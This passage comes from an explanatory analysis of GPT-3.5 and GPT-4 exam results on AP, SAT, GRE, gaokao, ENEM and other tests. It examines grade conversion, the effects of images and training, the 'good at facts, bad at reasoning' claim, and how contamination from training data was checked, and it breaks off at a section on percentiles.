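The calculators the team used relied on guidelines from before this change. Two newer calculators would give GPT-4's 54.1% a 3. RemNote, a flashcard company, estimates that a 3 runs from 43% to 56%, and in Fiveable's *AP English Literature AP Score Calculator 2027* a 3 appears to start at 54. A 3 is likely but not certain, because neither calculator has official cut scores and GPT-4 only just reaches Fiveable's cutoff. The essays would still be weak, at 7 points out of 18. For Calculus BC, RemNote puts a 4 at 49% to 61%, which agrees with the published grade.

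The percentiles beside the grades came from 2022 results. The report's range for a 4 in Physics 2, from the 66th to the 84th percentile, matches the shares in College Board's *AP® Physics 2 Student Score Distributions* (2022). So in English Literature, the team apparently assigned a grade by the old standard and then compared it with grades given under the new one. The report places a 2 between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, but among 2021 candidates it would have fallen between the 17th and 56th.

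College Board has since changed its standards for other subjects, including Biology and World History in 2022, Chemistry and both economics exams in 2023, and US History and US Government in 2024. Its list of changes does not include Calculus BC. The difference between GPT-4's 4 in Chemistry and a newer model's 5 could therefore partly reflect the change in standards. The section percentages are safer to compare if both models answered the same questions.

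GPT-4's 4 in World History is much harder to explain. It earned 94.5% on multiple choice and 90.9% on the written section, so its composite must have been above 90%. Because GPT-4 might have seen some questions in training, the team also scored each exam without the questions they had found in the training data, and reported the lower result. On the remaining World History questions, GPT-4 earned 92.5% on multiple choice and 80.0% on the written section. Either the calculator required an extremely high composite for a 5 or something went wrong in the conversion. The report gives neither the composites nor the cut scores, so it is impossible to tell which.

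### What could have moved a score

Giving the models solved examples with the questions probably helped them. Students get none during the exam, although most will have worked through practice papers beforehand. The sample essay may also have helped by leading the model to write at a suitable length. It may have been less useful in English Literature, because the sample was a general argument, while the exam asks for close analysis of a poem, a prose passage and a book of the student's choice.

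Other choices probably lowered the scores. The text-only runs lost marks because the pictures were missing, and the 512-token limit may have cut off long calculations. In Calculus BC, students must use a graphing calculator for 15 of the 45 multiple-choice items and two of the six written questions. OpenAI describes no calculator or other tool in its procedure, so GPT-4 apparently had to do the arithmetic for that third of the exam by writing it out.

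Chance could have raised or lowered a score. On English Literature multiple choice, GPT-4 has 40 of 55 correct in the grading table but 38 (69.1%) in a separate table in the report, which tests the effect of human-feedback training. Its English Language and Psychology scores each differ by one item between the two tables. None of these three sections contains pictures, so sampling is a likely cause of the differences.

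A small change in the composite score affects the grade only if it crosses a cut score. In Calculus BC, each multiple-choice item is worth 1.1 percentage points of the composite. With four fewer correct answers, GPT-4 would have had 48.3%, which is a 3 by RemNote's estimate. In English Literature, one point on one essay moves the composite by 3.1 percentage points, nearly as much as four multiple-choice items. Most of that grade comes from three essays, each written once by an unfinished version of the model.

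The company argued that versions of the model differed little, citing its comparison of GPT-4 before and after the human-feedback training. The two versions averaged 73.7% and 74.0% across the multiple-choice exams, but scores in some subjects changed much more. After the training, the Chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and the Microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The February and March snapshots were presumably much more alike than these two versions, but their grades in individual subjects could still have differed even if their averages were similar.

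Outsiders can check only part of this grading. The 2022 written questions and their rubrics are public, so anyone can give the questions to another model and mark its answers. To check the original grades, a reader would also need the exact multiple-choice papers, GPT-4's answers, the marks for each essay and the score calculators as they stood in early 2023. The report includes none of these. GPT-3.5's grades are even harder to check. It got a 1 in Calculus BC, but without its section scores, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how close it came to a 2.

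## What did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score in each subject?

In the grades OpenAI published in March 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.3 across the fifteen AP exams and GPT-4 averaged 4.3. Newer models have since surpassed both, so the grades are now a record of what language models could do at that time. The table lists the exams in order of how much the grade rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It also gives the share of marks GPT-4 earned in each section, with images included in the multiple-choice questions.

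| AP exam | GPT-3.5 grade | GPT-4 grade | GPT-4 multiple choice | GPT-4 written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculus BC | 1 | 4 | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Macroeconomics | 2 | 5 | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Chemistry | 2 | 4 | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Statistics | 3 | 5 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Biology | 4 | 5 | 96.7% | 85.3% |
| Microeconomics | 4 | 5 | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| Physics 2 | 3 | 4 | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| US Government | 4 | 5 | 89.1% | 82.4% |
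| US History | 4 | 5 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Art History | 5 | 5 | 81.3% | 100.0% |
| Environmental Science | 5 | 5 | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Psychology | 5 | 5 | 95.0% | 85.7% |
| World History | 4 | 4 | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| English Language | 2 | 2 | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| English Literature | 2 | 2 | 72.7% | 38.9% |

GPT-4 earned nine 5s, four 4s and two 2s. GPT-3.5 earned three 5s, five 4s, two 3s, four 2s and a 1. Nine grades rose, with the biggest rises in Calculus BC, Macroeconomics, Chemistry and Statistics, which were among the subjects where GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade of 5 in Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, so GPT-4 could not improve on it there.

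GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 2 on each of the two English exams. A single grade covers a range of marks, so GPT-4's essays could have been somewhat better without earning a higher grade. But both models also scored 4 out of 6 for writing on the GRE, so there was no gain on three separate tests of English writing, although each used only two or three essays.

GPT-4 also outscored GPT-3.5 in a small outside test. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 24 out of 40 points on a German university exam, 3.5 more than GPT-3.5. The graders marked GPT-3.5's answers without knowing that a machine wrote them, but they knew when they marked GPT-4's.

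### The SAT, the GRE and the effect of images

As with the AP exams, GPT-4's text-only scores are the fairer comparison with GPT-3.5.

| Test section | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4, with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT Reading and Writing (of 800) | 670 | 710 | 710 |
| SAT Math (of 800) | 590 | 690 | 700 |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
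| GRE Writing (of 6) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On the SAT, scores improved much more in mathematics than in reading and writing, and mathematics was again the section where GPT-3.5 had started lower. On the GRE, the text-only gains were about equal, at 11 points for verbal and 10 for quantitative.

Images raised only two of GPT-4's fifteen AP grades, Microeconomics and US History, each from 4 to 5. Without images, GPT-4 would have beaten GPT-3.5 in seven subjects instead of nine. In World History, GPT-4 earned a 5 on the full exam without images and a 4 with them. The published grades show a 4 for both runs because the text-only grade dropped to a 4 once OpenAI removed the questions found in the training data.

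Some of these differences are probably due to chance. GPT-4 scored higher on GRE Verbal in the run with images, even though the test consists of text. The difference was three correct answers on the full set of 40 questions.

AP grades can also fail to show the effect of images. OpenAI's separate comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training apparently uses text-only runs, since its figure of 67.5% for GRE Quantitative converts to 157, GPT-4's score without images. If so, GPT-4 answered 53 of the 80 Art History multiple-choice questions correctly without pictures and 65 with them. That gain of 15 percentage points is unsurprising in an exam about paintings and buildings, but GPT-4's AP grade was 5 both times.

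### Before and after post-training

OpenAI compared the GPT-4 base model with the version further trained on human feedback, using the multiple-choice questions of 28 exams or exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the further-trained version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI inferred that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pre-training and that the later training did not significantly affect it.

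This conclusion is reasonable for the average multiple-choice score, since a model that could not already answer the questions would be unlikely to score 73.7%. The evidence is weaker for individual subjects. The average across the AP exams fell slightly, from 76.7% to 75.5%, with scores falling in ten subjects and rising in five. Physics 2 rose from 62.2% to 71.1%, while Calculus BC fell from 66.7% to 57.8%. The typical AP score rose or fell by nearly six points. Each model has only one score per exam, so chance could account for some of these changes.

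The comparison also leaves out all written answers, so it doesn't show whether post-training improved the essays. OpenAI explained that it is hard to compare a base model fairly on written answers because the company's method of collecting essays probably favored a model trained to follow instructions. In multiple choice, by contrast, the solved examples in the prompt showed the base model what to do.

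OpenAI also added problems from the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, to GPT-4's pre-training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. These problems made up a tiny fraction of the data, but some of the mathematical ability that OpenAI credits to pre-training may have come from them rather than from general text.

### The gaokao

Zhong and colleagues tested both models on AGIEval's gaokao questions, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on GAOKAO-Bench, where teachers marked the written answers. The AGIEval figures below come from runs in which the model saw no solved examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering. The mathematics row uses AGIEval's multiple-choice set and GAOKAO-Bench's science-stream questions.

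| Gaokao subject | AGIEval: GPT-3.5 | AGIEval: GPT-4 | GAOKAO-Bench multiple choice: GPT-3.5 | GAOKAO-Bench multiple choice: GPT-4 | GAOKAO-Bench written: GPT-3.5 | GAOKAO-Bench written: GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 84.3% | 92.5% | 76.6% | 93.1% | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| Biology | 42.4% | 71.9% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 85.6% |
| Geography | 55.8% | 72.4% | 54.0% | 80.0% | 62.1% | 70.0% |
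| Politics | – | – | 45.3% | 75.9% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| History | 50.2% | 76.5% | 53.9% | 75.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Physics | 29.5% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 55.5% | 16.9% | 56.7% |
| Chinese | 33.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% | 53.9% | 33.9% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | 33.3% | 50.7% | 38.8% | 53.7% | 15.2% | 24.1% |
| Chemistry | 33.8% | 52.2% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 21.4% | 35.0% |

On both benchmarks, GPT-4 broadly did best in English, followed by biology, geography and history, and clearly worse in physics, chemistry, mathematics and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues converted the results into totals out of 750. GPT-4 scored 447 in the science stream and 485 in the humanities, compared with 300 and 368 for GPT-3.5.

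The gaokao results resemble the AP results in that scores on both exams are high in biology and history and lower in calculation-heavy subjects. The gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 differ, however. GPT-4's AP grade rose most in Calculus BC, but its score on written gaokao mathematics was only nine percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's. Its written gaokao physics score was more than three times GPT-3.5's.

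The English results seem to conflict because the exams test different skills. Gaokao English tests Chinese teenagers on a foreign language, while AP English Literature asks native speakers to analyze poems and novels. Gaokao Chinese, which includes classical texts and poetry, is more like AP English Literature, and GPT-4 did poorly on both.

The physics score in GAOKAO-Bench is low partly because of the question format. The physics set apparently consists of the benchmark's 64 questions with more than one correct option, since nearly all the physics percentages match scores possible on 64 questions with half marks for partly correct answers. Guessing earns very little on such questions. LLaMA-7b, a small open model that scored between 16% and 26% in the other subjects, scored 0.0% in physics.

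A standard correction for guessing makes the subjects easier to compare. If a model scores $a$ and blind guessing would earn $g$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

With four options and one correct answer, $g$ is 0.25. The correction lowers GPT-4's score from 75.6% to 67% in history, from 53.7% to 38% in mathematics, and from 44.4% to 26% in chemistry. Its physics score stays close to 55%. The correction is crude because a model with partial knowledge does not guess at random, but it suggests that GPT-4's performance in physics was closer to its performance in history than the raw scores indicate, and that chemistry was its main weakness.

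The language of the exam probably also affected scores, though it is hard to say how much. In AGIEval, GPT-4 scored 95.0% on SAT Math and 50.7% on multiple-choice gaokao mathematics, but these exams differ in difficulty as well as language. LogiQA allows a better comparison because AGIEval includes its 651 logic questions, from China's civil service exam, in both languages. When GPT-4 answered immediately, it scored 58.8% in Chinese and 49.3% in English. When it reasoned in writing first, it scored about 58% in both. These results show no general penalty for Chinese, although writing out the reasoning helped only in English.

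Evidence from other languages is also mixed. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) summarizes an earlier benchmark of exams in nine languages, in which GPT-4 struggled with non-Latin scripts and with languages that have little text online. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 63.2% on English multiple-choice questions from university courses and 48.0% on French ones, but on open questions it did slightly better in French, at 67.3% against 65.4%. A weakness in French should have lowered both scores, so the French multiple-choice questions may have been harder.

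### Brazil and Vietnam

Several groups tested GPT-4 on Brazil's 2022 ENEM, an exam from after most of its training data had been collected. Nunes, Primi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, removed the picture questions and compared three prompts. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* kept the picture questions, and *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) reports a further run on the full exam. GPT-4's humanities scores were all fairly close, but its mathematics scores ranged from near guessing to a good pass:

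| GPT-4 on ENEM 2022 | Humanities | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* | 93% | 23% |
| Nunes and colleagues, no examples | 94.6% | 40.9% |
| Nunes and colleagues, three solved examples | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| Nunes and colleagues, three examples with explanations | 94.6% | 72.7% |
| *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities*, images left out | 88.9% | 63.6% |
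| *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities*, images described | 95.6% | 68.2% |

Nunes and colleagues tested each model on the same questions with different prompts. GPT-4 answered 9 of the 22 mathematics questions correctly with no examples and 16 with three examples that included worked explanations. GPT-3.5's mathematics score also rose, from 18.2% with no examples to 54.5% with explanations. But its science score was lower when the examples included explanations (65.4%) than when they did not (84.6%).

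Missing images explain little of the gap between GPT-4's mathematics and humanities scores. On the 2023 ENEM, 19 of the 44 mathematics questions needed an image, compared with 6 of the 45 in humanities. Adding descriptions of the images raised GPT-4's score from 65.9% to 72.7% in mathematics and from 95.6% to 100% in humanities, so the gap narrowed by only about two points. With the same descriptions, GPT-3.5 scored 45.5% in mathematics and 93.3% in humanities.

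GPT-4's science results in Brazil also differed from its gaokao results. It scored 95.6% in Natural Sciences on the 2023 Brazilian exam, higher than its 93.3% in Languages, so its weakness in gaokao chemistry did not extend to every school science exam.

*Evaluation of ChatGPT in Solving the Illustration Exams* covers the specimen papers for Vietnam's 2023 school-leaving exam. ChatGPT, presumably running on GPT-3.5, scored 7.80 out of 10 in English, 7.75 in history and civic education, 6.75 in geography, 6.00 in biology, 5.75 in physics, 5.4 in mathematics and 4.75 in chemistry. The subjects rank in much the same order as in GPT-3.5's results on the other exams, where chemistry was also weak. These marks are hard to compare with newer ones because Vietnam changed its question formats and marking in 2025, as *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) describes.

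### "Good at facts, bad at reasoning"

Many readers of these results concluded that the models had memorized facts but could not reason. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) used the American, Chinese and Vietnamese scores to argue that GPT-4 did well in subjects where a "cramming strategy" works, such as history, geography and biology, and worse in subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics and physics.

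The AP table supports this view for GPT-3.5. It averaged 4.4 in the seven subjects with the most factual content (Art History, Biology, Environmental Science, Psychology, US Government and the two history exams) and 2.5 in the six with the most calculation or formal analysis (Calculus BC, Chemistry, Physics 2, Statistics and the two economics exams). This division is rough, since students also have to interpret experiments in biology exams. GPT-4 averaged 4.9 and 4.5 in the same two groups, so most of the gap in grades had disappeared within one generation of models.

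GPT-4's percentages show a wider gap, averaging 89% on multiple choice in the factual subjects and 70% in the quantitative ones. But the quantitative exams may be harder for everyone, as students' marks on the written Calculus BC questions suggest. Grades partly correct for difficulty, though they don't distinguish between scores above the cutoff for a 5. Together, the percentages and grades suggest that GPT-4 was still weaker at quantitative work, but by less than the percentages alone imply.

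English fits neither half of the slogan. GPT-4's lowest multiple-choice score, below even Calculus BC, was in English Language, which involves no calculation and little factual recall. Counting the analysis of an argument or a poem as reasoning could reconcile this score with the slogan, but would make it difficult to explain GPT-4's 95.5% on the written section of US History, which includes essays that have to argue a case from evidence.

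The abilities grouped under "reasoning" also did not improve together. AGIEval includes the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 80.6% on the LSAT's logical reasoning questions, which ask about short arguments, but only 34.4% on its analytical reasoning questions, which require arranging people or objects under a set of rules. On the AMC 10 mathematics competition, GPT-4 with images answered 5 of 25 questions correctly, the score expected from guessing among five options.

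GPT-4 was not reliably good at factual questions either. It scored 31.9% on AGIEval's knowledge questions from the Chinese lawyers' exam. In GAOKAO-Bench, the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE-Bot beat GPT-4 in multiple-choice chemistry by 66.1% to 44.4%, but ERNIE-Bot scored only 31.0% in English. Both models answered the same questions, so the subjects alone cannot explain which scores were high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores vary because subjects require different skills and because models were trained on different data. The ERNIE-Bot comparison points to training as at least part of the explanation.

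The errors themselves provide more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues had experts examine 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers on each exam and judge whether it had understood the question, recalled the right knowledge, reasoned correctly and calculated correctly. ChatGPT usually understood the question, and reasoning was the weakest of the four skills, which supports the common view. But the experts also found gaps in its knowledge of law, biology and physics, and mistakes in calculations involving chemical elements. The study covered only GPT-3.5, so its findings may not apply to GPT-4.

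*Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving* (2023) compares types of question within one subject rather than comparing subjects. ChatGPT correctly answered 147 of 250 questions from five years of Vietnamese mathematics exam papers. Most of its marks came from questions classed as knowledge or comprehension, and it solved few of those that required applying a method. This is good evidence that this older model struggled with longer problems, but it does not show that language models in general can't solve them. *V-Math* (2025) later reported a system that correctly answered all 250 questions in a set from the same years.

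GPT-4's scores also changed sharply in some cases when it was asked to think step by step before answering. On SAT Math in AGIEval, it scored 64.6% when asked for the answer immediately and 95.0% when asked to think step by step first. Much of the apparent inability to reason in 2023 therefore came from having to answer without writing out the steps. Step-by-step reasoning did not help on the gaokao's fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions, which had no answer options. GPT-4 scored 16.1% without it and 15.3% with it.

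## Had the models already seen the questions?

AI companies train language models on text from the web, where past papers, answer keys and study guides circulate widely. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may partly reflect exposure to the questions rather than the ability to work out the answers, so it is weaker evidence that the model has mastered the syllabus.

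### How contamination raises a score

The simplest case is a web page that prints an exam question with its answer. A model that has learned the page well can reproduce the answer without working it out. A page with the question but no answer helps the model much less.

Near-copies are probably more common than exact copies. A study guide may reuse a past question with a reworded opening or new numbers, and its worked solution will still fit the original. Paywalls do not fully prevent this. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on proprietary mock exams for financial analysts, but could not rule out that paraphrased reconstructions or online discussions of the questions had reached the training data.

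Suppose a share $c$ of the marks is contaminated, and exposure raises the model's success on those marks from $p$ to $q$. The whole score then rises by

$$c\,(q - p)$$

If a tenth of the exam has leaked into the training data and the model goes from 60% to 100% on that tenth, its overall score rises by four points. A small overlap therefore can't explain a high score, provided the evaluator has found all of it.

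### OpenAI's check

When GPT-4 came out, AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* charged that OpenAI "may have tested on the training data". OpenAI had checked for this itself. Its team removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the pre-training data, then drew three random 50-character strings from each question. They counted a question as contaminated if any of its strings appeared in the training data. They then rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

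The overlap varied widely. The table shows it for seven exams, along with how many multiple-choice questions GPT-4 (with images) answered correctly in each group.

| Exam | Overlap, whole exam | Matched questions right | Unmatched questions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Biology | 1% | 1 of 1 | 57 of 59 |
| AP US Government | 24% | 12 of 13 | 37 of 42 |
| LSAT | 39% | 25 of 39 | 51 of 61 |
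| AP World History | 47% | 15 of 15 | 37 of 40 |
| AP US History | 73% | 33 of 35 | 20 of 20 |
| AP English Language | 79% | 14 of 24 | 10 of 21 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 34 of 45 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI describes the overlap as a fraction of questions, but the AP figures appear to weight each section by its share of the marks. In English Literature, 45 of the 55 multiple-choice questions matched (81.8%), as did all three essay questions. Weighting the multiple-choice section at 45% and the essays at 55% gives 91.8%.

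A match does not mean that GPT-4 had seen the exam. The search covered the question and any accompanying passage, but not the answer. The exams with the most overlap quote poems, novels and historical documents, which appear on the web for other reasons. College Board published the English Literature essay questions in May 2022, after most of GPT-4's training data had been collected, yet all three matched. The search most likely found the literary extracts, or instructions that College Board repeats every year.

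On the LSAT, removing the matched questions raised GPT-4's score from 163 to 169. The matched questions were probably harder, since exposure is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at them. Its accuracy on AGIEval's LSAT questions varied widely by question type, so a different mix of types could easily produce a gap of this size. Likewise, on the exams where GPT-4 did better on the matched questions, those questions may have been easier.

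### Ten questions in English Literature

English Literature looks like the clearest case of inflation, but only ten of its multiple-choice questions were unmatched. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the matched questions correctly and 60.0% of the unmatched ones. With two more correct answers, it would have scored 80% on the unmatched questions, higher than on the matched ones.

It is possible to work out how often chance alone would produce a result like this. GPT-4 got 40 of the 55 questions right. If someone set aside ten of the 55 at random, the probability that exactly $k$ of the ten were among the 40 right answers would be

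$$\frac{\binom{40}{k}\binom{15}{10-k}}{\binom{55}{10}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. Adding the terms from $k = 0$ to $k = 6$ gives 0.26. So about one random draw in four would look at least as bad as the unmatched questions did, even if contamination had no effect at all. The data also fit a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from 17 points in favor of the unmatched questions to 48 points in favor of the matched ones.

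Removing the questions that matched the training data left no essays to score, so OpenAI gives no contamination-free grade for either English exam. The published 2s come from the full exams. If GPT-4 had seen the literature essay questions before, it gained little from them, given its low essay marks.

Combining the exams gives a better test for contamination than any single exam. Fourteen of the fifteen AP multiple-choice sections had at least one match, with 178 matched questions in all. GPT-4 answered 144 of these correctly. If it had done equally well on matched and unmatched questions within each exam, it would be expected to get about 141.5 right, typically varying by three or four through chance. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that contamination had little effect overall, at least for the kind of overlap its search could find. GPT-4 is also very unlikely to have owed its good AP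 grades to questions it had seen word for word in training.

### What the search misses

Fifty characters without spaces come to about ten English words. If a study guide changes one word in every ten, no string will match, even though a reader would recognize the question at once. The random sampling also loses some partial copies. If a share $s$ of a question's possible 50-character strings occurs in the training data, the chance that at least one of three random strings matches is

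$$1 - (1 - s)^3$$

which is 87.5% when half the strings occur there and 27% when a tenth do.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested this kind of search on Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They looked in that data for problems that teach the same solution as a benchmark question in different words, then ran the 50-character check on the matching pairs. It caught 6.5% of the pairs for one programming benchmark and 0.3% for another. Programming problems are an extreme case, since two versions of a task can share almost no wording. The check would presumably do better on lightly edited exam questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much better.

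Missed copies also undermine the comparison between matched and unmatched questions. If GPT-4's training data contained paraphrases of questions from both groups, they would inflate both scores and could still leave no gap between them. OpenAI also did not search its human-feedback training data. It argued that this set was far too small to be likely to contain any particular question, which is reasonable but untested.

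*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), a benchmark built from test-preparation books, explains that the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini give outsiders neither their training data nor a way to look up a document in it. Some researchers instead look for signs of memory in the model's answers. For *INS-ActBench* (2026), a benchmark based partly on actuarial exams, researchers showed models a question without its options and asked them to reconstruct the options. A model can work out the right answer, but it would usually need to have seen the wrong ones to reproduce them. Scores for recovering text options stayed in the 20s out of 100, mainly because the models often gave the correct option and missed the rest, which looks more like solving the question than remembering it.

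Where the training data is public, the overlap can be large. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4 was about 0.6%. Models generally did better on the leaked questions, except in the social sciences. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different company, also showed the advantage, scoring 14.2 points higher on the leaked humanities questions. Either Llama's training data contained the same questions or the questions that people copy around the web tend to be easier, and these figures don't show which.

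### Papers newer than the model

A model can't have memorized an exam paper that was first made public after its training. Newspaper trials of the 2026 gaokao and CSAT use such papers, as does a Chinese benchmark called GAOKAO-Eval. If a model's scores on older papers are inflated because those papers were in its training data, it should do worse on the new ones.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly do not find that models score lower on newer exams. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open models on the exam that Spanish doctors take to get a specialist training post. All four were more accurate on the January 2026 exam, which came out after the models did, than on exams from the previous seven years, by 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points. The new exam had only 194 scored questions, so each difference is uncertain by about six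 points either way. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also acknowledge that one new exam isn't enough to separate the effect of its difficulty from the effect of memorization. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports no consistent fall on recent editions.

Chinese high-school exams gave a different result. All five models tested for *LiveK12Bench* scored higher on exams from around June 2025 than on exams from March 2026, by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 7.0 for a small Qwen model. The researchers sampled both sets the same way and took the gap as evidence that newer exams reduce contamination. The March exams could also have been harder, since sets matched by subject and format can still differ in difficulty.

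Exam difficulty can change a lot from one year to the next. In Vietnam's school-leaving exam, a mark of 6 out of 10 in Economics and Law beat 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* therefore adjusted for the change in candidates' marks when comparing models' results across the two years. It found no statistically significant loss across ten subjects on the unseen 2026 exams, but describes this as a null result, not proof that contamination was absent. The adjustment is rough, because the study found almost no relation between how hard an exam was for candidates and how hard it was for models.

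Near-perfect scores make the comparison even less useful. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared results exam by exam, and GPT-5.4 scored between 98.9% and 100% on the text questions of all twelve first-stage exams. If a model can already answer almost everything without having seen the questions, $q - p$ is close to zero and exposure can barely raise its score. The steady scores are a good sign of the model's ability on these exams, but they show little about what was in its training data.

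The date of an exam matters as well as the date its questions are released. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* treats Japan's 2025 medical exam as unseen because the health ministry released the questions on April 28, 2025, after the training cut-offs of the four models tested. But candidates sit the exam in February, and Claude Opus 4.1's cut-off was in March, so candidates' recollections or a prep school's answers could have reached the web before then. The other three models had cut-offs in January 2025 or earlier, so the exam was new to them.

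### Withheld years

Kyriazi and colleagues tested their four models on the public Panhellenic papers and on the 222 withheld entries from 2026:

| Model | Closed, public years | Closed, 2026 | Open, public years | Open, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 72.5% | 80.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1% | 79.4% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| KriKri-8B | 56.7% | 72.1% | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 57.4% | 30.8% | 31.1% |

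Kyriazi and colleagues conclude that the overall rankings closely mirror those on the public papers, and in this table the order of the models is the same for both kinds of question. Scores on closed questions rose by 8 to 15 points, whereas they would have fallen if the models had relied on memorized past papers. Scores on open questions barely moved. The 2026 closed questions were probably easier.

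The rankings are uncertain because the withheld set has only 68 closed questions, and Gemma beat Qwen by just one question. When the prompt included five solved examples, KriKri, a small model adapted for Greek, tied with Gemma and beat Qwen on the withheld closed questions, although it had scored well below both on the public ones.

The 2026 papers are useful here because of their date, not because the researchers withheld them. Llama, Qwen and KriKri all came out in 2025 or earlier, before anyone sat the exams. The team also withheld papers from 2019, but those had been online for years, so results on them are weak evidence of whether current models had seen the questions.

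### Rewritten questions

An evaluator can also reword the old questions. A model that knows the subject should do equally well on both versions, while one that has memorized the original wording should do worse on the new one. *Test of Time* (2025) summarizes a series of studies in which scores consistently fell on rewritten questions. But scores can also fall because the new version is harder.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, corrected for this by subtracting the fall that a clean model shows on the same questions:

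$$\left(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{reworded}}\right)_{\text{model}} - \left(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{reworded}}\right)_{\text{clean}}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. The correction matters a great deal. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions, rewording alone cost clean models about 21 points. To check the method, they used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It measured an average inflation of 18.7 points for those models, and close to zero for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. It failed for models trained on the reworded versions, which newly written questions did catch.

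They then applied the method to 47 public models on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school science questions. The reworded questions ranked the models in almost the same order as the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is good evidence that contamination had not distorted the order of those models, most of which are now old. It is weaker evidence about how inflated the scores were, because the subtraction cancels any exposure that the "clean" model shared. If all the models were trained on the same past papers, their scores could all be too high even though the ranking was correct.

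### Familiar question types

Even a new exam paper follows a familiar pattern, because setters have to keep to the syllabus and format so that students can prepare. A later gaokao paper could repeat the 2022 question about $z/(z\bar{z} - 1)$, discussed earlier, with $z = 2 - i$ in place of the original number. The new question would not be in the training data, but a model that had learned the routine would work out $z\bar{z} = 5$ and answer $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}i$.

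Spiesberger and colleagues tested how far the gains from training on near-copies of test questions carry over to other questions. They trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the story-based reasoning puzzles in a benchmark called MuSR, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy on the unpracticed half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the practiced half. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but Olmo was already close to guessing on that set, so this is only weak evidence that the gains don't carry over to it. With a more realistic four near-copies per puzzle in 10,000 training examples, scores on the unpracticed half were still 10 to 11 points higher than without them. Near-copies did not raise scores on a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, while near-copies from one programming benchmark also raised scores on a different one.

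Students also practice on past papers, and their results are not considered contaminated. Doing well on new questions of the usual types is the right evidence that a model commands the syllabus. It is much weaker evidence that the model understands the subject, since the model may have seen far more worked examples than any student and may depend on the format. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. For AP Calculus, the second benchmark could use problems that require the same mathematics but look nothing like those on an AP paper.

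## What does a percentile against human candidates mean?

A model's exam mark means little to a reader who doesn't know how people do on the same exam, even if the model has never seen the questions. A percentile gives that comparison, and OpenAI reported one for most of GPT-4's exam results. But the same answers can earn very different percentiles depending on which group of people the model is compared with.

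A percentile also depends on how the group's scores are spread. The GRE's verbal and quantitative sections share a scale, and the same people take both. In OpenAI's table, a verbal score of 165 is at about the 96th percentile, while a quantitative score of 163 is at about the 80th, because more candidates score highly in mathematics.

### Why AP percentiles come as ranges

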